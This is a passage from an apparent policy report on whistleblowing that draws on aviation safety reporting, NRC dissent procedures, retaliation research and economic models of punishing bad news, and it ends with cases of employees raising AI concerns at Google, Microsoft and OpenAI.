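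The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided to collect such reports, but it also punishes pilots who break the rules, so it asked NASA to run the system and agreed to pay for it. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes how it works. Anyone can send in a report. An analyst reads it and removes anything that could identify the sender. NASA puts some reports in a public database, and if a report points to a hazard, NASA alerts an organisation that could fix it.

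Pilots have a personal incentive to report. If someone breaks a rule by accident and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA may still record a violation but will generally not impose a fine or suspend the person's licence. This protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, cases that show a lack of competence, or people the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. The FAA also may not use the reports themselves as evidence for penalties, unless they concern accidents or crimes. NASA passes those reports on to the authorities with the names attached.

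NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, and has had over 2.3 million since 1976. In February 2026 it received 8,846:

| Reporter | Reports |
|---|---|
| Airline and air taxi pilots | 4,695 |
| Private and other general aviation pilots | 1,418 |
| Flight attendants | 1,302 |
| Military and other | 672 |
| Air traffic controllers | 266 |
| Mechanics | 260 |
| Dispatchers | 233 |

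That month NASA issued 36 alerts. Over 50 years it has issued about one for every 280 reports. That rate would be very low if each report were meant as an alarm, but it is acceptable here because a report doesn't stop a flight and takes little effort to read. A thousand dull reports may together show that one runway keeps confusing people.

NASA admits that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented, but credits it with contributing to several improvements, including the 1981 rule against non-essential conversation in the cockpit during critical stages of a flight. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports can't be used to measure how common a problem is. The number of reports does show that people trust the system enough to use it, or at least value the immunity.

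However, nobody has to act on an alert. The system is good at finding hazards that recur across many flights but poor at stopping a specific flight the next morning, so it would have been little use to Roger Boisjoly on the night before Challenger's launch.

Parts of aviation's reporting system would transfer well to AI companies, because they too could unknowingly repeat each other's mistakes. But the FAA can offer immunity only because it can take away a pilot's licence. Where no regulator licenses the people who train AI models, there is no penalty to waive, so an engineer has less to gain from reporting. Anonymity is also harder to promise. A pilot is one of thousands who might have misread a chart, but if only five people know about a failed test on an unreleased model, their managers can probably guess who reported it. Airlines lose little by telling competitors that an approach to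 Dulles is confusing, but a lab that describes a near miss may reveal what it is building.

### Differing professional opinions at the NRC

An NRC employee who disagrees with an agency decision can file a "differing professional opinion". Unlike a report to the aviation system, it carries the employee's name. A panel, usually including one member chosen from people the employee has suggested, reviews it and reports to a senior manager. The manager has to decide in writing, and the employee can appeal, normally to the Executive Director for Operations, who runs the NRC's staff. Employees can also object to a draft before it becomes final, through a process called non-concurrence.

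The best-known case concerns Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the Californian coast where Michael Peck had been the NRC's senior inspector. In 2013 he argued that newly studied faults nearby could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and that it should shut down until its owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, showed that its equipment could withstand the shaking. The NRC rejected his opinion and, in 2014, his appeal. It held that the plant was safe to run and that earlier analysis of a stronger earthquake already covered the new faults. Only a large earthquake could fully test that judgment, but Peck did get a reasoned answer from people with the authority to act, which is more than Leon Ray got for his memos about the O-rings.

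Some NRC staff have preferred to raise concerns outside the agency's differing-opinion process. In 2016 seven of its electrical engineers petitioned the agency as private citizens, using a procedure meant for the public. They asked it to make plants fix a weakness in their power supply that a 2012 incident at the Byron plant in Illinois had exposed. The petition made their concern public, whereas a differing opinion normally becomes public only if its author agrees.

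The NRC forbids retaliation, but some employees have said that raising a differing view harmed their careers. Their complaints don't establish how often this happens, but the worry is understandable. The senior manager who decides the case may run the office that made the disputed decision, and a lukewarm appraisal a year later would be hard to trace to retaliation because it could have many causes.

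The panel is probably the part most worth copying. It gives dissenters at least one reviewer they trust, and they don't have to persuade their own boss. But a lab that upholds an employee's objection to a release loses revenue itself, whereas the plant's owner bears the loss when the NRC orders a shutdown. The colleagues on the lab's panel may also own shares in the company. Federal law constrains the NRC's managers, and Congress and an inspector general oversee them. If no regulator enforces a company's procedure, the company can change it whenever an objection becomes too expensive.

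## How often people who report are punished

Estimates of how often people suffer retaliation for reporting range from 16% to 82%, depending on whom the researchers studied and what they counted as retaliation. Most of the people studied had reported fraud, harassment or other misconduct that had already happened, and none of the studies looked separately at people who accurately forecast a disaster. The figures are therefore only a rough guide to how often engineers are punished for predicting, for example, that a seal will fail.

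### Famous whistleblowers and large frauds

The retaliation rate of 57–67% given earlier comes from Beri and Baker's *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (2026). They drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers and read interviews and news reports about them. They found retaliation in 17 cases and could not tell in three others, which is why the rate is a range. At least 27% of the whistleblowers faced harassment, at least 20% unjustly lost their jobs, and four received death threats. Speaking up harmed the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%. Erin Brockovich, who exposed pollution by Pacific Gas and Electric, was among those who benefited, but she did not work for the company.

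Beri and Baker acknowledge that the sample contains only well-known people whose reports had some effect. It is also so small that, even if the 30 people had been chosen at random from all whistleblowers, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

The bias towards famous cases could make estimates of the retaliation rate much too high. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of every 1,000 people who report suffer retaliation, and that newspapers cover 10% of them but only 1% of the other 900. The newspapers would then cover 10 people who suffered retaliation and 9 who didn't. A researcher relying on this coverage would estimate a rate of 53%, when the true rate was 10%.

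Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, used lawsuits rather than famous whistleblowers to find 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles on each to work out who had first exposed it. Employees had done so in 27 cases, and ten of them hid their identities. Of the 17 whose names came out, 14 (82%) said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Many told reporters they would not do it again.

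Five of the 17 sued for wrongful dismissal. Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether these companies had fired people for raising the fraud internally, or whether some employees had exposed the fraud in revenge for being fired. The sample also leaves out employees who warned a manager about a fraud and got no further, even if the manager then punished them. In the Enron case, the press called Sherron Watkins the whistleblower, but Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal because its reporting set off the scandal.

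### Ordinary employees

General workforce surveys reach people whose reports never made the news. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Business Ethics Survey* (2023) covered 75,495 employees in 42 countries. In the median country, 65% had seen misconduct in the past year and 72% of those had reported it. Of the people who reported, 46% said they had suffered retaliation after some or all of their reports.

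Multiplying these figures implies that more than one employee in five suffers retaliation every year. Medians do not multiply exactly, but the result should be roughly right. That rate seems too high. In its *Global Integrity Report*, the consultancy EY asked a broader question, yet only 16% of employees said they had either faced retaliation or seen someone else suffer for reporting misconduct, compared with four in ten board members. The surveys also disagree about how many people report. Wetherell and Pendell's *Only 4 in 10 Employees Report Unethical Behavior*, which uses data from the polling company Gallup, puts the share at 40% instead of 72%.

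The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's own estimate of the US retaliation rate rose from 22% in 2013 to 44% in its *Global Workplace Survey* (2018). Retaliation may have doubled, but the Initiative has also changed the companies that collect its data, which may explain some of the rise.

| Source | Whose experience | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck and colleagues | 17 named employees who exposed large frauds | Dismissal, forced resignation or changed duties, by their own account | 82% |
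| Beri and Baker | 30 well-known whistleblowers | Retaliation described in interviews and the press | 57–67% |
| Ethics & Compliance Initiative | Employees who reported misconduct in the past year | Anything they felt was retaliation | 46% |
| EY | Employees in general | Retaliation they had faced or witnessed | 16% |

Survey respondents decide for themselves what counts as retaliation. One may mean being fired, and another a bad shift or a cold reception at lunch. Some will also blame their report for treatment that had other causes, which inflates the reported rate. The Initiative's sample biases the rate downward, because it included only people with jobs and so missed anyone who had been fired for reporting and was still looking for work.

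Company hotlines record far fewer complaints. NAVEX, which sells reporting systems to employers, collected 2.37 million reports from 4,052 organisations for its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026). In 2024 the median organisation received 1.57 reports per 100 employees. About 3% of reports that year alleged retaliation, according to JD Supra's *Signals Show Heightened Stress on Workplace Cultures*. So only about one employee in 2,000 formally complained of retaliation, compared with the one in five implied by the Initiative's survey. Much of the gap must come from slights too small to report to a hotline, but people who have already suffered for one report also have good reason not to file another.

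Company investigators upheld 16% of employees' retaliation complaints in 2025, the lowest rate for any of the 24 types of report that NAVEX tracks. Motives are hard to prove and some of the complaints are surely mistaken, but the rate may also be low because companies are judging their own managers.

The rate of punishment is probably well below 46% for routine reports to a supervisor. It is probably above half for people who, under their own name, accuse a large organisation of something serious to outsiders. The rate for a researcher at a frontier lab who objects to a release would fall between the two, since the objection is internal but puts a lot of money at risk.

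### What predicts retaliation

*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) is a meta-analysis that pools 193 correlations from earlier studies, drawn from 26 samples covering 18,781 people. It concludes that the circumstances in which someone reports may predict retaliation better than the characteristics of the person or of the wrongdoing. If so, an organisation can't expect to stop retaliation by hiring braver or more tactful people.

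They also found that the factors they studied predicted what people said they would do better than what they actually did. Wetherell and Pendell also report that employees overwhelmingly say they would report unethical behaviour, but most who come across it do not. Surveys asking lab staff whether they would speak up will therefore probably overstate how many would.

Punishment seems to depend partly on whether the accused organisation has power over the person who reports it. Dyck and colleagues also followed the careers of outsiders who exposed frauds. None of the 17 journalists they tracked had been demoted a year later, compared with 12% of colleagues in similar jobs, and 18% had been promoted, compared with 10%. Financial analysts who exposed a fraud were less likely to fall in their profession's rankings than others covering the same company. Auditors did worse. A company was more likely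 to replace its auditor if the auditor had exposed the fraud than if someone else had, and the auditors who exposed frauds did not clearly gain other clients.

These groups are small, and the analysts were already unusually successful when they spoke up. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a company can dismiss an employee or replace an auditor, but it can't demote a reporter at the New York Times. An outside body that a frontier lab pays to examine its models would be in much the same position as the auditor.

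### How legal complaints end

In the United States, many employees who suffer retaliation can complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department. One of the laws it enforces is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal to protect people who report fraud at listed companies. On paper the act favours employees, who have to show only that their report contributed to the employer's action against them. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

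Employees who filed retaliation complaints under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act nearly always lost. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) examined every complaint filed in the act's first three years. OSHA decided 361 of them and found for the employee in 13, or 3.6%. Employees who went on to a hearing before a Labor Department judge won 6 of 93 decisions. The Center for Public Integrity (2011) counted 21 complaints upheld and 1,211 dismissed by May 2011, a success rate below 2%.

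OSHA's latest published figures run to September 2023. The table shows six-year totals of these figures for Sarbanes-Oxley and for the laws that protect airline and nuclear workers, whose reports are more likely to concern physical danger.

| Outcome, fiscal years 2018–2023 | Sarbanes-Oxley | Aviation | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA found for the employee | 9 (1%) | 13 (3%) | 2 (1%) |
| The two sides settled | 156 (19%) | 81 (17%) | 43 (27%) |
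| OSHA dismissed the complaint | 466 (58%) | 330 (68%) | 91 (57%) |
| The employee withdrew or went to court | 172 (21%) | 60 (12%) | 23 (14%) |
| Total | 803 | 484 | 159 |

Employees won 9 of the 475 Sarbanes-Oxley cases that OSHA decided, or 1.9%. Moberly's win rate also counts only decided cases. Employees who get anything now mostly get it through settlements, which accounted for 19% of outcomes, up from 12% in Moberly's data. Some companies may settle because the employee has a strong case, so the win rate may understate how many complaints had merit. Others may settle because it is cheaper than fighting the complaint.

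Most of these employees lost on legal grounds, so the low win rate does not show that most of them were wrong about why they had suffered. OSHA rejected about two-thirds of Moberly's cases without deciding whether the employer had retaliated, and the judges rejected nearly all of theirs the same way. Some employees worked for a private subsidiary that the act did not clearly cover, or had reported a kind of fraud it did not cover. A third of those who lost before a judge had missed the deadline, which was then 90 days. Judges ruled on why the employer had acted in only about nine cases, and employees won 56% of them.

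Poor investigations were also to blame. The Labor Department's inspector general audited OSHA whistleblower cases from the year to October 2009 and found that about 80% of the investigations had missed at least one of eight essential steps, according to Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA's whistleblower program*.

Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the protections in Sarbanes-Oxley led employees to expose more frauds. Financial rewards seem to have worked better. Under the False Claims Act, people who reveal fraud against the federal government can collect 15–30% of the money it recovers. Two employees in the sample received $35 million each, and a third received $70 million. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The share of frivolous lawsuits was lower in healthcare, so the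 rewards do not seem to have caused a surge in false claims. However, these rewards come out of recovered money, and a warning that prevents a disaster leaves none to recover.

### How many reports prove correct

In 2025, the median organisation in NAVEX's data fully or partly upheld 44% of the allegations it investigated. The rate varied considerably by subject.

| Type of report | Share upheld in 2025 |
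|---|---|
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 83% |
| Health and safety | 64% |
| Accounting and auditing | 46% |
| Harassment | 45% |
| Discrimination | 32% |
| Retaliation | 16% |

These rates exclude reports with too little information to judge, so the share of all reports that lead to a confirmed problem is lower. The high rates for safety reports are encouraging, but warnings about AI may be much harder to confirm, as in the false-alarm calculation earlier. An investigator can see whether a guardrail is missing, but can't check in the same way whether a model will behave dangerously after its release.

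Organisations upheld 50% of reports from people who gave their names and 34% of anonymous ones. Some anonymous reporters may be less careful, but complaints are also harder to investigate when the reporter can't answer questions. NAVEX's system lets anonymous reporters return to answer them, and in the median organisation only 31% returned. Anonymity protects people from retaliation but makes it somewhat less likely that anyone will confirm what they reported.

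### Whether reporting helps the organisation

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied nearly two million reports that NAVEX had handled for more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more internal reports later faced fewer government fines and major lawsuits, and the amounts involved were smaller. This is evidence against a worry executives might have, that a busy hotline is a sign of trouble.

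*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the same two researchers, gives the size of the effect from an earlier draft of their paper. They compared companies one standard deviation apart in hotline use, roughly the gap between an average company and one that only a sixth of companies exceed. Over the next three years, the company with heavier hotline use had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements. They found no sign that employees at companies with heavier use also complained more to regulators.

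The result is good evidence against treating a large number of reports as a bad sign, because if more reports simply meant more wrongdoing, the companies with more reports should have faced more lawsuits. It is weaker evidence that hotlines prevent lawsuits, because the companies that used them most were also more profitable, and those with weaker corporate governance used them less. Good managers may both encourage employees to report and keep the company out of court. If so, a badly run company would gain little from copying only the hotline.

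Much of the savings could come from resolving disputes with employees before they sue, rather than from catching physical dangers. About 55% of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, and only 8% concerned workplace safety. Lawsuits and fines are common enough to compare across a thousand companies, but disasters on the scale of Challenger are too rare for the same method to show whether internal reports prevent them.

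## Why managers punish people who bring bad news

Companies with more internal reports tend to face fewer lawsuits and fines, so a manager who punishes people for reporting may well hurt the company. To explain why managers do it, psychologists have mostly studied how people react to unwelcome news, while economists have mostly studied what managers and employees stand to gain. Some of their theories explain why employees stay silent much better than they explain why managers punish those who speak up.

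### Dislike of the messenger

*Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports 11 experiments on how people judge someone who delivers bad news but did nothing to cause it. In the first, a research assistant drew a number from a hat to decide whether each participant won $2, and a colleague read it out. The losers found the colleague less likeable than the winners did.

The later experiments narrowed down the cause. *“Shooting the messenger” is a psychological reality* (Warren, 2019) describes one in which participants imagined getting a biopsy result from one nurse while another nurse was there to arrange a follow-up appointment. When the news was bad, they thought less of the nurse who gave it but not of the other one. In another experiment, people bet 50 cents on whether a newspaper headline would have an odd or even number of words. Those who lost suspected that the researcher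 who told them had wanted them to lose.

John and colleagues think that people look for a reason behind chance events and settle on whoever is nearby. Participants disliked the messenger more when the bad news was unexpected, and less when they knew that the messenger meant well. In one experiment, participants also judged the messenger less competent, which would make a warning less convincing.

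This is good evidence that bad news by itself can make people dislike whoever delivers it, because in the first experiment only chance separated the winners from the losers. But the participants were dealing with strangers over small sums or imagining a scene, and they only gave low ratings, which is a much smaller step than firing someone. Still, an engineer who objects to a launch is asking for a delay and perhaps implying that someone made a mistake, so managers may react more strongly than people who have lost $2. Dislike of the messenger also doesn't explain why Thiokol sidelined Roger Boisjoly but not Arnold Thompson, who brought the managers the same news on the same evening.

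Messengers who expect a bad reaction may soften the news, a tendency psychologists call the MUM effect, for "minimizing unpleasant messages". According to *Physicians’ Lived Experience of Breaking Bad News in Clinical Practice*, physicians often play down a serious diagnosis for fear that the patient will lose hope. An engineer who plays down a problem avoids some of the manager's dislike but gives the manager a weaker warning.

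### Threatened competence

A warning often implies that the manager has missed something. Managers who doubt their ability may find this especially threatening, and they can protect their self-image by avoiding criticism or thinking less of the critic.

In a 2014 study reported by Fradera (2014), Nathanael Fast, Ethan Burris and Caroline Bartel surveyed 41 managers at a multinational oil company and 148 of their staff. Managers with less confidence in their own abilities asked for their staff's views less often, and their staff spoke up less. The researchers then ran an experiment in which they made some participants feel less capable as managers. Because they were more defensive, these participants gave worse evaluations to an employee who spoke up and were less willing to act on the employee's idea.

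*The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) found that managers rated people who wanted to change how things were done as worse performers than people who spoke up in support of existing policies, and backed their ideas less. According to the Institute for PR's *Topic: Upward Communication*, one of the three studies took place in 281 restaurants, where supervisors rated the managers who ran them. Some of the challengers there may really have been worse at their jobs, but Burris found the same pattern in two experiments.

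Warnings seem riskier than other kinds of challenge. *Voice Echoes* (Nieberle and Fladerer, 2025) reviewed 163 articles on what happens after employees speak up, and separated suggestions for improvement from concerns about harm. People who made suggestions tended to feel proud and speak up again, while those who raised concerns felt more anxious and drained and tended to speak up less afterwards. Encouragement from a manager reduced the anxiety. One reason for the difference may be that the good intention behind a warning is harder to see, which fits the finding that people dislike a messenger less when they know the messenger means well.

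A study that Notre Dame describes in *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee manager relationships* found that a good relationship with the manager does not solve this. Employees who felt close to their managers were no more likely to raise concerns, and the managers were no more receptive to those concerns.

A threat to a manager's sense of competence explains why they are hostile to an employee who has criticised their work. It explains less well why people further up retaliate. Charles Locke, Thiokol's chairman, moved Allan McDonald, but even a very confident chairman might have done that to protect the company's relationship with NASA.

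### Rewards for agreeing

In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), the economist Canice Prendergast showed that employees may slant their reports towards the boss's opinion even if the boss is neither insecure nor vindictive. The problem starts when a boss can't tell how carefully an employee has worked. A boss who has looked into the same question can reasonably compare the two answers and treat a close match as a sign of good work.

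Suppose that an engineer has to estimate the chance that a part will fail, and that the reward is larger the closer the engineer's report is to the boss's own estimate, *b*. The engineer should then report the best available guess of *b*. An engineer who has no idea what the boss thinks should simply be honest, because both of them are trying to estimate the same thing. But once the engineer learns something about the boss's view, the best report moves towards it. In a simplified version of the model, the engineer reports

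*r* = (1 − *k*)*e* + *kb*,

where *e* is the engineer's honest estimate and *k* runs from 0, if the engineer knows nothing about the boss's view, to 1, if the engineer knows it exactly. If the engineer thinks the chance of failure is 20% and the boss thinks it is 2%, the report falls from 20% at *k* = 0 to 11% at *k* = 0.5 and 2% at *k* = 1. By then the boss is only hearing an echo.

A firm can make its staff more honest by rewarding agreement less, but they will then have less reason to work hard on finding the answer. Bosses can also keep their opinions to themselves until everyone has reported. Robert Lund changed his recommendation at Thiokol only after hearing what NASA's officials and Jerry Mason thought, which fits the model but doesn't prove that Lund was trying to please them.

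The model also explains a mild form of punishment. A boss who is fairly sure of the 2% figure will, in good faith, take a report of 20% as a sign of careless work and rate the engineer lower. But this penalty should disappear once events show that the engineer was right. That doesn't fit what happened at Thiokol, where the trouble for McDonald and Boisjoly began after the accident.

### Shared denial

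In *Groupthink* (2013), another economist, Roland Bénabou, offered an explanation for why whole groups ignore bad news. People in his model enjoy looking forward to good outcomes and dread bad ones. They can avoid the dread by ignoring bad signs, but then they make worse decisions. Whether ignoring bad signs is tempting depends on what everyone else does.

Suppose an employee holds shares in a company whose main product is failing, and can't sell them. Facing the truth would be worth 20 to the employee, who could start looking for another job, but it would also mean dreading the coming loss. If colleagues accept the bad news and stop funding the product, the dread subtracts only 10, so the employee is better off facing the truth. If they keep funding it, the loss will be larger and the dread subtracts 50. The employee can't stop them, and is then better off not thinking about it. Each person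 who denies the problem therefore makes denial more tempting for the next.

Denial spreads like this only when other people's denial makes the bad outcome worse for you. If the product is merely disappointing, colleagues who overrate it may work harder and make your shares worth more. That makes the truth easier to face, so denial tends not to spread. In a hierarchy, denial usually spreads from the boss to the staff, because the boss's mistakes harm the staff more than their mistakes harm the boss.

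In this model, people have a reason to silence or shun anyone who insists on bad news, because that person takes away their hope. But they might all have been better off if they had agreed beforehand to protect dissenters. This is a good argument for setting up protections before a crisis, when nobody yet has a particular warning to resent.

During Columbia's flight, Linda Ham remarked that there was not much NASA could do about any damage. Her remark fits this account of denial, since bad news is only painful if nobody can act on it. But a manager who was worried about the schedule, or simply wrong, could have said the same thing. Explanations based on denial generally have this weakness, because from outside, someone in denial looks much like someone who has made an honest mistake. Evidence that people avoided easily obtained information that could have changed their minds would be stronger.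 Ham did avoid such information when she cancelled the request for images, but even that is ambiguous, because she also thought the images would be useless.

### Deterrence and legal risk

Harford (2010) writes in *Listen to the bearers of bad news* that bad news hurts, but there is rarely a logical reason to punish the messenger. One such reason is to discourage future messengers. Suppose a manager loses 10 points when a good engineer leaves, and 2 points for each warning because of delays and awkward questions. Pushing the engineer out then benefits the manager if it prevents more than five further warnings, even if the manager likes the engineer and thinks the warning was right.

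For deterrence to work, colleagues have to understand why the engineer left, and the company has to be able to give a court some other reason. This makes deterrence hard to prove.

In 2018 British regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of the bank Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter that criticised his handling of a senior appointment. FREE Policy Briefs, a series written by economists, argued that such a mild penalty clearly signalled to prospective whistleblowers that a chief executive could try to unmask them and face only a fine. Staley may have acted out of anger or curiosity, but the effect on other employees could be much the same.

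Legal risk is a separate motive. In many legal systems, a company that knew about a danger can face heavier penalties than one that overlooked it, and a written warning helps prove that it knew. An executive may therefore want to keep warnings off paper, whether or not they are true.

General Motors discouraged written warnings without having to fire anyone. In 2008 it trained employees to avoid words such as "defect" and "safety" when writing about problems with its cars. American regulators published the training slides in 2014, when they fined the company for its long delay in recalling cars whose ignition switch could cut the engine while someone was driving. Anton Valukas, a lawyer the company hired to investigate the delay, reported that some employees had taken no notes at important safety meetings because they thought GM's lawyers didn't want any.

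Retaliation may begin only after a disaster, as it did for Boisjoly. Legal risk helps explain this timing, because the person who gave the warning then becomes a witness. But punishing a witness is legally foolish, since it can lead to a second lawsuit and give the witness a reason to say more. Neither lawsuits nor deterrence seems necessary to explain why supervisors at a restaurant chain give low ratings to managers who want to change things.

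### Why protection can make reports less believable

Legal protection should bring in more reports because it makes employees less afraid of retaliation. But it may also attract weak reports, including some from people who mainly want to keep their jobs.

| | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who report a real danger | 50 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Employees who report a danger that isn't there | 25 of 900 | 180 of 900 |
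| Share of reports that are right | 67% | 33% |

If investigating a report costs 1 and finding a real danger saves 2, investigating is worthwhile only when more than half the reports are right. Without protection, the company investigates all 75 reports and finds 50 dangers. With protection, it gets 270 reports, fewer than half of them right, so if it can't tell which are right, it is better off ignoring them all. Protection then nearly doubles the number of true reports, but the company finds no dangers.

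But if each danger found saves 10, investigating is worthwhile as long as more than 10% of reports are right. The company then checks all 270 reports and finds 90 dangers instead of 50. So weak reports can cancel out the benefit of protection when investigations are expensive compared with the harm they prevent, but much less easily when the harm would be enormous.

In *Whistleblower protection*, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020) tested this with students in Hamburg, who played in groups of four: an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander. The employer could break a rule for profit, which cost the bystander money. The employee could report the employer, truthfully or not, and the prosecutor then decided whether to pay for an investigation. Half the employees were so unproductive that the employer would gain by replacing them. The results reported here come from a version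 of the study circulated in 2018, and compare 120 students who had no protection with 120 for whom any report ruled out dismissal.

| | No protection | Any report protects |
|---|---|---|
| Productive employees who reported real misbehaviour | 64% | 89% |
| Unproductive employees who reported real misbehaviour | 76% | 97% |
| Productive employees who reported an innocent employer | 14% | 38% |
| Unproductive employees who reported an innocent employer | 23% | 81% |
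| Share of reports that were true | 71% | 58% |
| Share of reports investigated | 93% | 65% |

Protection made employees much more willing to report real misbehaviour, but prosecutors trusted the reports less. Multiplying the rates suggests that without protection about 65% of misbehaviour led to a report and an investigation, and with protection about 60% did. Employers behaved no better under protection.

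The payoffs in the game help explain why. A prosecutor who investigated gained 10 points if the report was true and lost 20 if it was false, so one who cared only about points should have investigated only if more than two-thirds of reports were true. Protection happened to push the share of true reports from just above that threshold to just below it. If catching misbehaviour had earned enough extra points, a 58% chance that a report was true would have been enough to justify investigating. The experiment shows that weak reports can undo the benefits of protection, but not how often this happens in real companies.

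In another version, protection went only to employees whose reports proved correct. False reports fell to 5% among productive employees and 19% among unproductive ones, while true reports stayed common. Mechtenberg and colleagues don't recommend this as policy, because real investigations are slow and sometimes wrong. They cite Brigitte Heinisch, a geriatric nurse in Germany who had correctly reported her employer. Several German courts refused to reverse her dismissal before the European Court of Human Rights ruled in her favor. The rule would also work poorly for warnings about disasters, because a warning that leads to a fix may never be proved correct.

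Financial rewards can raise a similar problem. *Whistleblowing* (Bigus and Momsen, 2023) surveys economic theory and finds that rewards give people a stronger incentive to expose misconduct but may also have unwanted side effects. However, Dyck and colleagues found that large rewards in American healthcare did not seem to cause a surge in false claims.

### Poor performance and mixed motives

Some people who give warnings are also bad at their jobs or break rules, and an employer may dismiss them for that. In 1971 a school board in Ohio decided not to rehire a teacher named Fred Doyle. The board said this was because he had told a radio station about a new dress code for teachers and had made obscene gestures at two students.

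In 1977 the US Supreme Court held that Doyle had to show that the call to the radio station was a motivating factor in the board's decision. The board could still win by showing that it would have made the same decision without the call. The judges did not want a weak employee to become harder to dismiss by saying something controversial. Doyle eventually lost. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act demands stronger proof from employers. In a 2024 case against the bank UBS, the Supreme Court held that employees suing under the act don't have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate.

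Judges in these cases have to work out what would have happened if the employee had said nothing. Real companies can't run that comparison, but Mechtenberg and colleagues could. These are the dismissal rates from the part of their experiment without protection:

| Employee | Dismissed after reporting | Dismissed without reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Productive | 30% | 1% |
| Unproductive | 99% | 97% |

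About 97% of productive employees dismissed after a report would otherwise have kept their jobs, compared with about 2% of unproductive ones. Dismissal after a report is therefore strong evidence of retaliation if the employee was productive, but almost none if they were not.

An employer lost 10 points by dismissing a productive employee and, because the groups changed at random every round, had little to gain by making an example of anyone. Some employers dismissed productive employees anyway, apparently just to be rid of a person who had reported them. That supports the explanations based on dislike or anger, at least among students playing for small sums.

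In a real company it is much harder to tell who was productive. The person who judges the work is often the one who received the warning, and Burris found that managers rate challengers as worse performers. A poor review written after a warning is therefore weak evidence that the employee was doing badly. Retaliation may also have made the employee's work worse, since it is hard to do a job well after losing your team.

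Some people complain because they are already in trouble. Mechtenberg and colleagues quote a study of New York City's government that found some poorly performing employees filed whistleblower claims to keep their jobs as long as possible. Others sincerely overrate their contribution. *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard* (Burris, Detert and Romney, 2013) found that employees got worse ratings and were more likely to lose their jobs if they thought they spoke up more than their managers thought they did. Their managers may not have been listening, or these employees may have misjudged other parts of their work as well.

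Records from before the warning are the most useful evidence of whether a manager retaliated. If an employee had good reviews for five years and a terrible one a month after objecting to a release, retaliation is a likely explanation. If the manager had already started the dismissal process before the objection, retaliation is much less likely. It also matters whether the person who made the decision knew about the warning, and whether the company's stated reason has changed. Whether the warning was correct matters less, because an employer can retaliate against someone whose warning was wrong, or dismiss someone whose warning was right for an unrelated reason such as theft.

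When an employer says it dismissed an employee for breaking a rule, comparisons with colleagues can help show whether the rule was an excuse. If ten people forwarded confidential files to personal accounts and the company dismissed only the one who had complained about safety, the rule was probably an excuse. Comparisons help less when the employee broke the rule to give the warning, for example by handing test results to a regulator or a journalist, because there may be no colleague who did the same thing for another reason. The employer can then truthfully say that it acted because of the disclosure, and the dispute is about whether the employee had a right to make it.

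Outsiders can rarely check most of this. Companies keep personnel files private, and a settlement may stop both sides from talking about what happened.

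## Employees who raised concerns at Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, 2020 to 2025

AI companies had disputes over internal warnings for years before the dismissals of 2026. For most of these disputes, outsiders have only the employee's account, a short company statement and perhaps some leaked documents.

### Gebru at Google and Jones at Microsoft

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led an AI ethics team at Google, wrote a paper with colleagues about large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They warned that the models used a lot of energy, picked up prejudices from their training text, and wrote fluently enough to mislead people. Gebru's manager had approved the paper, but executives blocked it, according to AIWI. Gebru objected internally and said she would leave unless Google met certain conditions. Google said the paper ignored too much relevant research. It also said it had accepted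 Gebru's resignation, but she said Google had fired her. About 7,000 people signed an open letter about her treatment, and Google later reorganised its work on AI ethics.

The paper has held up fairly well, mostly because it described problems that researchers could already measure. Whether those problems were a reason to hold back from building larger models depends more on values than on the paper's accuracy.

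Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, had a concern that was easier to check. He found that Copilot Designer, the company's image generator, would make violent and sexualised pictures, and anyone who doubted him could test this by typing in a request. He raised the problem internally, then took it to the Federal Trade Commission and the US Senate. Microsoft said it was committed to addressing employees' concerns under its own policies. It kept the tool on the market but changed some of its safety features, and Jones seems to have kept his job.

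### Aschenbrenner's security memo

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's team for controlling future AI systems more capable than people, wrote a memo about the company's security, which he thought was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models or the research secrets behind them. He described what followed in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A few colleagues and senior people read the memo, and most found it helpful. A few weeks later OpenAI had a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The board apparently pressed the executives about security, and the executives were very unhappy with him. Human resources gave him a formal warning, and he said someone there told him it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage.

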